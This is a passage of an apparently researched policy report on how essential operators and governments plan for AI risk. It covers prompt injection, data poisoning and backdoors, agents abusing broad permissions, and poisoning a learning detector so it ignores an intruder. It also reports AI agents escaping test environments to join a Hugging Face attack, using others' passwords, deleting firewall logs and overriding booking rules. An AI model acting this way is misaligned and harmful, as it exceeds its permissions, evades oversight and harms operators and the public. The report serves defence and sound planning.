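States outside the inner circle could respond sensibly because others had supplied the warning and the replacement standards. But if an attack on these common standards succeeded, every country that had followed the advice would have the same problem at the same time. On 30 November Anthropic had published a different finding, a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, though experts judged that it fell far short of breaking either one as used today. To limit the shared risk, the NSA also wants systems in which engineers can easily replace one algorithm with another.

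### The case for working at home

Sceptics of deeper cooperation can point out that very little of this work takes place at international meetings. The European Commission considers applying fixes harder than disclosing flaws or releasing the fixes. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that Whitehouse compared the move to new encryption with the Y2K bug, when organisations around the world had to update their systems before the year 2000. No foreign institute will replace a hospital's old servers or check that its paper operating list is up to date. A government that neglects these jobs gains little from an early warning because it cannot act on it.

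Cooperation can also leak dangerous knowledge, because every additional government that receives the details of a weakness is another place from which a spy could steal them. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

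The danger of leaks is a good reason not to publish an attack method, but a weaker reason for withholding it from trusted allies. The original holders may not be able to keep it secret either. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. If spies stole the findings, allies who had not been told would face an attacker who understood their encryption better than they did.

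Political opposition also limits cooperation. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Because so many leading developers are in the United States, a system of global control would achieve little without US participation. Proposals for a new international institution face the same obstacle.

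Trump's rejection of control did not rule out sharing warnings, however. Ten weeks later, American officials warned the public about encryption, having already told the British. But allies have no assurance that this will continue. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* describes American policy as unpredictable and finds that Washington gives too little weight to its allies' interests. A prudent government would plan for warnings that come late or not at all.

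### Which tasks are still shared?

Backups, paper fallbacks, the replacement of old equipment and most patching are domestic tasks that a state can begin without an international agreement. Other countries also benefit when a state does them well.

Thousands of operators in many countries depend on the same few maintainers to repair common software, but one government or bloc can start helping without the others. The European Commission plans to pair important open-source projects with sponsors, who would supply skilled people or AI tools, and users outside Europe would also get the repaired code. Changing encryption takes wider agreement because both ends of a connection must support the new method, and a state that upgrades alone still has to exchange data with banks and airlines that have not upgraded.

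States should share first-rate evaluation because it is expensive and takes skill. A state does not need its own institute if it can get the results of a good one and has staff who understand them. Investigators also need foreign help when evidence is abroad, for instance in the logs of a foreign company that supplies a hospital's scheduling agent.

The strongest reason for states to cooperate is to get early warning of what new models can do. A government can pay for patches and perhaps hire its own evaluators, but it cannot buy information that a foreign company and a foreign intelligence agency have decided to withhold. In December, Britain got such information through an old intelligence partnership that most states do not have.

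## What must an operator add to its resilience plan when it relies on AI?

An essential operator can decide which AI systems to use, what they may access and how it would keep running without them, though it cannot make foreign governments share their warnings. It mostly needs ordinary cybersecurity, which it should already have. AI adds new things to steal or tamper with, and a kind of attack that nobody knows how to stop completely. It also creates a risk that seemingly separate services will fail together because they run on the same model.

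### The framework and the guidance

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind, divides security work into six functions: govern (decide who is responsible and how much risk to accept), identify what needs protecting, protect it, detect trouble, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft for NIST, applies the framework to AI. For each of the framework's 106 desired outcomes, it sets out what AI changes for an organisation that runs AI systems, defends itself with AI, or faces attackers who use it. Often AI changes nothing. For example, 22 of the 31 outcomes under "govern" require only standard practice against attackers who use AI.

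Allied security agencies have published more specific advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines and water pumps. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025) issued guidance on AI supply chains with partners in seven other countries and updated it in March 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), by the same centre and five partner agencies, covers AI agents. None of these documents is law, but many operators also have legal duties.

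Some of the advice responds to real attacks. The supply-chain guidance cites an AI library that attackers compromised in 2024 to put cryptocurrency-mining malware on the computers of people who installed it. It also cites 2025 research in which malicious model files got past the security checks of popular sharing sites. Other parts are expert opinion. Megas and colleagues call their choice of priorities "a subjective exercise". The guidance on agents illustrates all five of its risk categories with invented scenarios and gives no figures for how much any of its measures reduces the risk.

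NIST's draft is also unfinished. The agency took comments until January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, the project's page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

### Govern: deciding what the AI may do

CISA advises operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job. If it would, the operator can avoid the damage an AI system might cause by not installing one. In CISA's example, a fictional company considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying, the company sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. Setting targets beforehand also gives managers a reason to remove a system that misses them.

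CISA says large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. ASD's ACSC and its partners would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A hospital's scheduling agent would not qualify, because it reads patients' referral letters and a mistake can delay an operation. But the same agencies observe that agents increasingly support mission-critical work, so resilience plans have to cover agents that the advice would exclude.

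Someone must also be accountable for what each AI system does. Megas and colleagues rank this in the third tier of priority for ordinary AI systems and in the first tier for AI that defends a network, though they stress that a third-tier ranking does not make it unimportant. A resilience planner could reasonably rank it higher for ordinary systems. If the agent moves nurses out of intensive care at night, the person on duty needs the authority to switch it off without first finding a manager.

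An operator can get some protections only before it signs the contract, because a supplier has little reason to grant them later. The supply-chain guidance from ASD's ACSC suggests audit rights, continuity requirements and limits on the supplier's use of customer data for training. CISA wants vendors to disclose where their products contain AI and to let the operator turn those features off. It also suggests asking whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, because if it can't, a cut cable would stop the hospital's scheduled surgery.

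### Identify: what the operator now has to protect

An operator cannot protect an AI system that it doesn't know it has. Suppliers increasingly add AI to products that customers already own, so a hospital may acquire an AI feature without deciding to buy one. Megas and colleagues want inventories to list models, agents, access keys and data, along with their connections and permissions. An AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components, can record the origin of the training data and the model's known limitations.

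Model weights are the most valuable of these assets to their developer. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and search it for weaknesses without time pressure. A hospital that rents access to a model never holds the weights, so preventing their theft is mainly the provider's job. Theft becomes the hospital's problem if it has trained a model on its own records. According to the supply-chain guidance, attackers can sometimes work out from a model whether a particular record was in the training data, or even extract parts of the data. Attackers can also use weights to get malicious code into the hospital's systems. Some file formats let a model run hidden code when someone loads it, and attackers can hide pieces of malware among the weights themselves, which antivirus software may not scan.

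Training data needs protection from tampering as well as theft. Tampering, or data poisoning, may make a model worse in general, make it fail on a particular kind of case, or give it a backdoor. A backdoor is the hardest of these to find by testing, because the tester would have to happen to try the input that triggers it.

Instructions are easier to overlook because they are only text. An agent works from standing instructions that its operator wrote and notes that it keeps in memory between tasks. Anyone who can edit either can change what the agent does without changing its code. A hospital should therefore control changes to this text as strictly as it controls changes to software.

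An agent also needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or digital certificates that let it into other systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a fictional purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act on their behalf.

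### Protect: keeping bad components out and permissions narrow

Checking data and models before they enter the organisation is easier than finding the damage afterwards. The supply-chain guidance recommends keeping outside data on isolated machines until it has passed tests, and approving each version of a model separately. It also recommends file formats that store a model's numbers without any executable code, and notes that these formats rarely have significant drawbacks.

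A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows that the file has not changed since its publisher released it, but it will still match if somebody poisoned the data before publication. Buying from a reputable source reduces that risk but does not eliminate it. The guidance also suggests training several models on different data and comparing their answers, since a poisoned model's answers may differ from the others. This takes much more computing and staff time, so it suits high-risk uses better than low-risk ones such as sorting parking permits.

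The most dependable protection when using AI agents is to limit what they can do. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire when the task ends. The system should check permissions at every request, because an approval given when the agent started may be out of date. An agent should not be able to expand its own permissions or alter the logs.

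The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has permission to write anywhere on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence. Better training might have taught the agent to refuse, but removing its access to the logs would have protected them either way. A scheduling agent with no access to the intensive care roster cannot move the nurses on it, whatever it has read or concluded. This protection fails if the agent can find somebody else's password, as agents did in the summer's incidents, so the hospital also has to keep passwords out of shared files.

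CISA recommends that industrial operators send data from the control network out to the AI system without giving that system lasting access back in. An AI system that predicts pump failures, for example, needs temperature readings but not control of the pump.

### Why prompt injection persists

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally firm separation. Developers can label the operator's text and train the model to give it priority, but the model still has to infer from the words which parts are instructions, and it can get this wrong.

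A filter for malicious instructions must distinguish them from the legitimate requests that fill referral letters, such as "please see this patient within two weeks". An agent that ignored every request would be useless. Meanwhile, an attacker can keep rewording a malicious request. If a filter catches 99% of malicious letters and an attacker sends 300 different versions, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

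In May 2026, the agencies judged that strong controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks to language models and agents. They added that tests of agents' security may give different results after small changes in wording, and may only partly resemble real use. They believe these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A supplier's claim that its filter stops nearly all injections is therefore hard to check.

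AISI's later tests, in July 2026, fit this assessment, though they do not measure the extent of the problem. In those tests, agents left instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used. This shows that some of the most capable models of 2026 still acted on text they happened to come across, although it was not prompt injection in the usual sense because nobody was attacking the agents.

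An operator should therefore assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and limit the harm the agent can do when it does. Narrow permissions help most. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want a person to approve actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Approval protects less if the person sees only the agent's summary of the proposed action. A clerk who approves a change to the operating list should see the old list, the new one and the letter that prompted the change.

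### Detect: noticing a system that is running but wrong

A faulty model can be harder to notice than a crashed server because it may go on producing plausible answers. One common cause is drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer match its training data. For example, a scheduling agent that learned from last year's operations may underestimate how long a new procedure takes, causing the afternoon list to overrun every day without any attack on the system.

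To catch this, staff need a source of information that does not depend on the AI. CISA suggests that industrial workers check an AI system's output against other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. In the hospital, a ward manager can count the nurses. Operators also need to know what normal, safe behaviour looks like so that they can tell when the system departs from it.

An agent's logs should show what it read, which tools it used and what it changed, under an identity that distinguishes it from human staff. Agents produce so many log entries, many of them repetitive, that the important ones are hard to find. More alarms do not necessarily help. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which one is hostile. A monitor that catches 99% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Staff would soon stop reading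 the alarms. CISA therefore advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur. It makes sense to check the few actions that could do serious harm more closely than the rest.

### Respond and recover: preparing to stop the AI and undo its work

A hospital that uses an AI agent in its booking system needs a way to stop the agent and cancel its credentials while the booking system keeps running. If staff can stop the agent only by shutting down the booking system, they will hesitate, and will cause an outage when they do it. CISA recommends that existing emergency procedures include ways to bypass or replace the AI, and that operators set thresholds in advance for going back to a system without AI. This avoids an argument during an emergency about whether things are bad enough to switch. The plan should also include the AI supplier, because its staff may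 be the only people who can see what the model was doing.

Recovery normally means restoring a clean backup. With an AI system, the operator has to restore the model, its instructions, its memory and its permissions to versions that worked together. Restoring the model alone would leave any malicious instruction in the system's memory. Poisoned training data can be harder to recover from, because the poisoning may predate the oldest backup. The operator may then need a different model or a newly trained one.

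Restoring an AI agent's software does not undo the actions the agent has already taken. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small Australian case in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. If an agent removed a hospital patient from a waiting list, staff could put the patient back if they had a record of the change, but they could not give back a missed appointment. A delay before important changes take effect would give staff time to cancel them.

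### When two services are really one

Resilience planners often protect an important service by adding a backup, but the backup is little help if both rely on the same flawed component. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Unconnected operators can all fail together in the same way if they use the same product.

Suppose a hospital has two AI scheduling services, each available 99.5% of the time and so down for about 44 hours a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025, which amounts to about 13 minutes a year. If both services use the same model and always fail together, the second adds no reliability, and the hospital has no scheduling service for the full 44 hours, about 200 times as long.

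Most pairs of services fall between these extremes. Let *q* be the fraction of time each service is down, here 0.005, and let *β* be the share of that downtime that comes from causes affecting both. Both services are then down for approximately *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)² of the time. The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap.

| Share of downtime from common causes | Time both services are down each year |
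|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 100% | 44 hours |

If even 1% of each service's downtime has a shared cause, the time without any service triples. The 99.5% availability figure is an illustration, and an operator would have to estimate both availability and the shared portion of downtime from its suppliers' records. For any two reliable services, as the shared portion grows, shared causes soon account for far more of the time without service than coincidental failures do. Reducing shared causes therefore usually helps more than making either service slightly more reliable.

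Shared causes of failure are easy to miss because two products with different names may send their requests to the same model, run in the same data centre or depend on the same login service. The operator may have to ask each supplier which model it uses and where that model runs, and ask again when the contract comes up for renewal, because suppliers change models.

The calculation also covers only services that stop. A flaw in a shared model can make both services give the same wrong answer while appearing to work normally. The guidance on agents recommends having redundant agents check each other's outputs, but this check is weaker if both agents run on one model and read the same letter, because a sentence that misleads the first may well mislead the second. Their agreement would then give staff false reassurance. Using different models makes the check more valuable, though models trained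 on much the same data could still share some mistakes.

### Working without the AI

A manual fallback can be useful without being very reliable, as long as it does not depend on the model. If the hospital's paper system worked nine times in ten when the AI was down, it would cut the 44 hours without scheduling to about 4.4. That is slightly better than adding a second AI service that shares a tenth of its failures with the first. For industrial systems, CISA recommends that every process using AI be able to revert to manual operation or traditional rule-based automation.

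During an outage, clerks can't book operations as fast as the agent does. If the agent books 60 a day and the clerks can book 20 by hand, a two-day outage leaves 80 patients without a date, and the clerks can't catch up until the agent returns. The plan therefore has to state which patients come first and which work can wait. It should also state after how many days the hospital would have to send patients elsewhere.

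An operator's staff must also remember how to do the work without AI. CISA warns that workers who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook a danger because the AI did. This is plausible, but CISA cites no study of how quickly such skills fade or how much practice preserves them. It suggests that keeping people involved in decisions helps to maintain their training, but approving a list the AI has drawn up gives them little practice in drawing one up themselves. An operator can get its own evidence by running a few shifts a year without the AI and recording how much work the staff complete. If that amount falls between exercises, the plan's assumptions about capacity are out of date.

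Switching to another AI provider would preserve more capacity than reverting to paper, but it takes preparation. Official guidance offers little help beyond advice to put continuity requirements in contracts. Instructions written for one model may produce different behaviour in another, so the operator has to test the replacement with its own data and permissions before an emergency, when an untested system would add a new risk. The operator also needs copies of its instructions and records in a form the new provider can use.

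Another possible backup is an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware, like the one Hugging Face used in July. The operator then takes on the supplier's work, including checking the model file, updating the software and paying for machines that may sit idle most of the year. A large hospital group might manage this, but a small clinic would probably do better to fall back on paper.

### Using AI for defence

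AI can also help an operator find and repair damage. Megas and colleagues suggest using it to sort security alerts, decide which systems to restore first and draft incident reports. Using AI to sort alerts worked for Hugging Face in July. But the company has unusual expertise in AI, and a hospital with two security staff should not expect the same result.

Letting AI act on its findings is riskier. A defensive agent that can block network traffic could cut off the pharmacy because of a false alarm, causing the kind of disruption it is meant to prevent. Megas and colleagues want organisations to assign responsibility for automated blocking and to measure how many of the system's alerts are correct, how many attacks it misses and how often people overrule it. In July 2026 ASD's ACSC (2026) advised organisations using agents for defence to consider live monitoring, records of the agents' actions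 and a way to stop them. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the agency also wants autonomy to increase only as confidence in the agents grows.

Attackers can also train a defensive system to ignore them. Megas and colleagues describe a detector that keeps learning from everyday traffic. An intruder repeatedly triggers the detector without disrupting the network. Over time, the detector learns to treat this activity as a false alarm and raises no alert when the intruder uses it in a real attack. The operator can prevent this by turning off learning from live traffic or by checking new data before the detector learns from it. Without live learning, the detector adapts more slowly to genuine changes, so someone has to retrain it from time to time.

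The operator should include defensive AI in the common-cause calculation too. If one model both schedules the hospital's operations and monitors its network, a single outage stops the scheduling and leaves the security team without that monitoring, possibly during an attack that caused the outage. At a minimum, the alarms should be able to run without that model, even if they then detect fewer attacks.

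## How do the European Union's resilience laws cover AI?

The European Union regulates AI and resilience through several laws, of which only the AI Act is mainly about AI. The others apply to AI because it is software, or because an essential operator depends on it. For example, a hospital, the company that sells it a scheduling agent and the developer of the agent's underlying model answer to different laws.

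### The laws and whom they bind

Some of these laws are directives, which bind companies only once each member state has written them into national law. The rest are regulations, which apply directly everywhere in the Union.

| Law | Form | Whom it binds | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS 2 | Directive | Operators in 18 sectors, including health | National laws due by October 2024 |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Directive | Operators that a government names as critical | Names due by July 2026 |
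| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Regulation | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Since January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Regulation | Makers and sellers of connected hardware and software | Fully from December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Regulation | Providers of the systems and organisations that use them | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Regulation | Model developers | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

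NIS 2 requires operators to manage the risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from direct suppliers, and to have backups and a plan for keeping services running. It has no instructions for running an AI agent, but the European Commission considers that the duty to manage risks already covers risks from AI. The Commission also wants operators to install security fixes faster to prepare for more frequent AI-powered attacks.

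The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers hazards such as floods, sabotage and pandemics, and leaves cybersecurity to NIS 2. It matters for AI mainly when a failure has a physical cause, since a flooded data centre can stop a hospital's AI agent just as a cyberattack can.

For financial firms, DORA replaces most of the NIS 2 duties with more detailed ones. A bank must consider whether a new contract would make it too dependent on one technology supplier. If the supplier supports a critical function, the bank also needs a plan for leaving that supplier. NIS 2 has no equally specific rule for hospitals, although a hospital can be just as dependent on one AI model.

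The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design products securely and handle vulnerabilities after sale. The AI Act adds rules for particular uses of AI. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, make human oversight possible and protect the systems against attacks such as data poisoning.

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread through the many products built on a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, so the Act covers both attackers' use of AI and harm caused by AI itself.

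### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as those for managing staff or running critical infrastructure, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

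The rules do not cover a high-risk system already in use before its deadline unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply. This gives vendors a reason to sell early and change little. It also raises the question of whether replacing an AI agent's underlying model, which vendors may do several times a year, counts as a significant design change. A new model could change how the agent behaves far more than a redesign of its screens would.

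The Omnibus loosened some rules, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that those for general-purpose models stayed on schedule and that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces them, gained new powers over some AI systems. The office can inspect companies, accept binding commitments from them and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that an infringement continues. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

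In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to NIS 2 that would simplify the rules on which country supervises a company, improve data collection on ransomware and give ENISA a larger role in supervising cross-border operators, according to the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies*. Operators still have to follow the 2022 directive.

### The hospital, its vendor and the model's developer

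Suppose that the hospital is large enough for NIS 2, and that its vendor built the scheduling agent on an American developer's model.

NIS 2 applies to the hospital regardless of how the AI Act classifies the agent. The hospital must consider what would happen if the agent failed or an attacker took it over, assess the vendor's security, and have another way to keep its services running. A recent paper copy of the operating list, and staff who can work from it, would help meet the last of these duties.

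The AI Act gives the hospital further duties, such as human oversight and keeping logs, only if the agent is a high-risk system, which it may well not be. The Act's entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals. The high-risk list also includes software that ranks emergency patients and software that assigns work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits. An agent that only matches surgeons, theatres and dates would probably fall outside the list, although its mistakes could cancel a day of surgery. If the vendor added a feature that judged how urgently patients need treatment, the agent might become high-risk as a triage system or a medical device.

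The vendor's security duties depend partly on how it delivers the agent. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that the hospital installs, together with any cloud processing the software needs. It generally does not cover a service that staff use entirely through a browser, although NIS 2 may bind the vendor as a cloud provider. Either way, since 2 August 2026 the vendor must make sure that patients who exchange messages with the agent know it is an AI.

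The developer has to document its model and give information to companies that build on it, including the vendor. The hospital gets whatever the vendor passes on. If the agent enters the intensive care roster without permission, investigators will want the developer's logs, but none of these laws gives the hospital a direct right to see them. The hospital has to negotiate rights of access and audit itself, whereas DORA requires a bank's supplier contracts for critical functions to include them.

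Supervision is also split between national authorities, which oversee the vendor's agent, and the AI Office, which oversees the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the hospital had bought the agent from the model's developer, the AI Office would oversee both.

The laws limit some duplication. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting those of the AI Act, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices, which have their own security rules. But after a single failure, the hospital, the vendor and the developer may still have to report to different authorities.

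### The Action Plan of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the Commission published its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI. The plan cannot impose legal duties. Its nine key actions are mostly services and guidance, and the Commission has not given a budget for any individual action.

| Key action | Due | What it creates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An EU capacity to evaluate AI models | 2027 | A call for organisations to build it, then a service |
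| 2. A blueprint for access to AI with advanced cyber abilities | Late 2026 | Guidance, with no new duty for developers |
| 3. A secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence | Late 2026 | A service whose users pay their own costs |
| 4. ENISA advice on AI-powered threats and on using AI for defence | From mid-2026 | Guidance |
| 5. Better handling of software vulnerabilities | From mid-2026 | An intention, resting partly on existing NIS 2 duties |
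| 6. A campaign to repair critical open-source software | Late 2026 | A service that relies on voluntary sponsors |
| 7. A Grand Challenge on repairing vulnerabilities with AI | Late 2026 | Support for developers |
| 8. Access to publicly funded AI computing centres | No date | An intention to provide a service |
| 9. Training for cybersecurity staff | Late 2026 | A service |

The capacity to evaluate AI models could matter most in the long run. The European Commission notes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It wants a European body that can check developers' claims and give early warning of dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. This body would help the AI Office but would not decide whether developers have complied with the law. The Commission also plans to set criteria for judging which outside evaluators are competent.

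The access blueprint deals with how American companies choose who gets early use of their strongest models. It would specify which European organisations should qualify and how they should keep the access secure. It should also set out what the EU would do if a company or a foreign government withdrew a model. The Commission will explore buying access jointly with member states. The blueprint would not be legally binding on developers.

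An operator could use the testing platform to try out AI tools on simulated infrastructure before using them on real equipment. Each participant supplies its own tools and pays for its own access to a model. A large power company could make good use of this, but a small hospital would have nobody to run the tests.

Actions 5 to 7 address AI finding flaws faster than people fix them. NIS 2 already requires member states to run policies for disclosing vulnerabilities, and the Commission wants them to update those policies. The open-source campaign would add a catalogue of AI-powered repair services, and the Grand Challenge is meant to produce a system that helps security teams throughout the repair process. Governments can also use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms, to scan critical infrastructure for weaknesses.

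Under the plan, the EU is also putting €200 million into AI for cybersecurity and into the security of AI by the end of its current long-term budget. Three research projects on automated monitoring and repair are due to start at the end of 2026. Cyber and AI companies can also compete for part of a €100 million investment in defence technology.

There is little evidence so far that the plan's measures have been delivered. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the AI Office reported on the plan to an advisory forum on 16 November. The European Commission's summary, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on 24 November, still described the blueprint, the testing platform and the Grand Challenge as future work. A summary is weak evidence of what officials have finished, and measures due in late 2026 were not yet overdue.

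### The Commission's powers over developers

The AI Act gives the Commission much stronger tools against model developers than the Action Plan does. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials may also interview a company's staff, and employees can report violations confidentially, according to Fortune (2026).

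The AI Office first used these powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the first letters to 24 August. The Commission confirmed the letters publicly on 29 August. In some, the AI Office asked about safety, security and outside evaluation. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

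OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before the public knew, an official said in a report carried by Euronext. The Commission later judged the information the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. It sent each company two formal requests and received replies on 24 November, KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected organisations in the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

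In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies to the October requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the position on 6 December. Some outlets had called the requests an investigation, but the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, found a violation or imposed a fine.

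### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A legal analysis in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that the Act's definitions support the same exemption. The definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research before their release, and a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack seems to fit this exclusion because OpenAI never meant to release it.

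The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory. The phrase does not fit an accidental escape well, because OpenAI intended its agents to stay offline.

A Commission official has interpreted the rules more broadly, saying that the Commission will not apply them during testing but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This interpretation could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The companies could argue that a model can affect the EU market without being sold there.

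The Commission could also rely on companies' duties for models they already sell. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. Bloomberg's sources say the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack and is already on sale, than for the unreleased research model. OpenAI might still object that the version it tested had weaker safeguards than the one it sells.

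The timing of the break-ins may cause a further dispute. They happened between April and July 2026, when the duties on developers already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Whether the exemption covers pre-release tests matters beyond these cases, because developers will keep running them. If it does, the Commission can act on what a model does once it is on sale but has little power over the developer during testing, when the outsiders in these cases were harmed.

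### Overlap, dependence and uneven enforcement

Critics of the AI Act disagree about whether it demands too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made cosmetic changes and gave Brussels more time. The Omnibus does leave most of the high-risk requirements in place, though postponed. It also removes some overlap, since AI in machinery now falls under machinery law instead of the Act's direct high-risk rules. In its November 2026 report on the state of European cybersecurity, ENISA called the interplay between different laws a growing concern, according to TRT Haber's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*. Simpler rules would help the hospital's lawyers, but would not by themselves give the hospital access to a developer's logs.

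Campaigners for stricter enforcement worry that the heaviest duties depend on what developers report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to use its full powers, up to removing models from the market, and to build the capacity to verify companies' claims. The planned evaluation body would partly meet these demands, but it is not due until 2027. The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

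Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) criticises the Action Plan for offering mostly recommendations while Brussels negotiates for access to American models such as Mythos. The Commission acknowledges this dependence and warns in the plan that others could "suddenly switch off" the foreign systems Europe relies on. It plans to use open models now and build European ones later. The €200 million for AI and cybersecurity was never meant to pay for a frontier model, which the Commission thinks would cost hundreds of billions. Most of that money would have to come from private investors. Until Europe has its own models, contingency plans and downloaded models are more realistic protection against a sudden loss of access.

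Enforcement also varies because much of it is national. Member states had until October 2024 to put NIS 2 into national law, yet in July 2026 the Commission was still urging them to do so "as a matter of urgency". A hospital in a state that has not done so may have weaker legal duties than one across the border that uses the same AI agent. ENISA, however, finds that states are broadly aligned and that most have reached a mature level. The average score is 71.53 out of 100 on its cybersecurity index and 66.72 for putting policy into practice, though individual states may be much weaker.

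## How do the United States, the United Kingdom and Asia-Pacific states plan for AI?

The European Union can order the developer of a frontier model to open it for inspection. The United States and Britain have more experience testing such models, but their institutes still rely on the developers' consent. Singapore, Japan and Australia place most of their binding duties on the operators of vital services. China also requires developers to go through official checks before launching many AI services to the public.

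### The United States: many agencies, few duties

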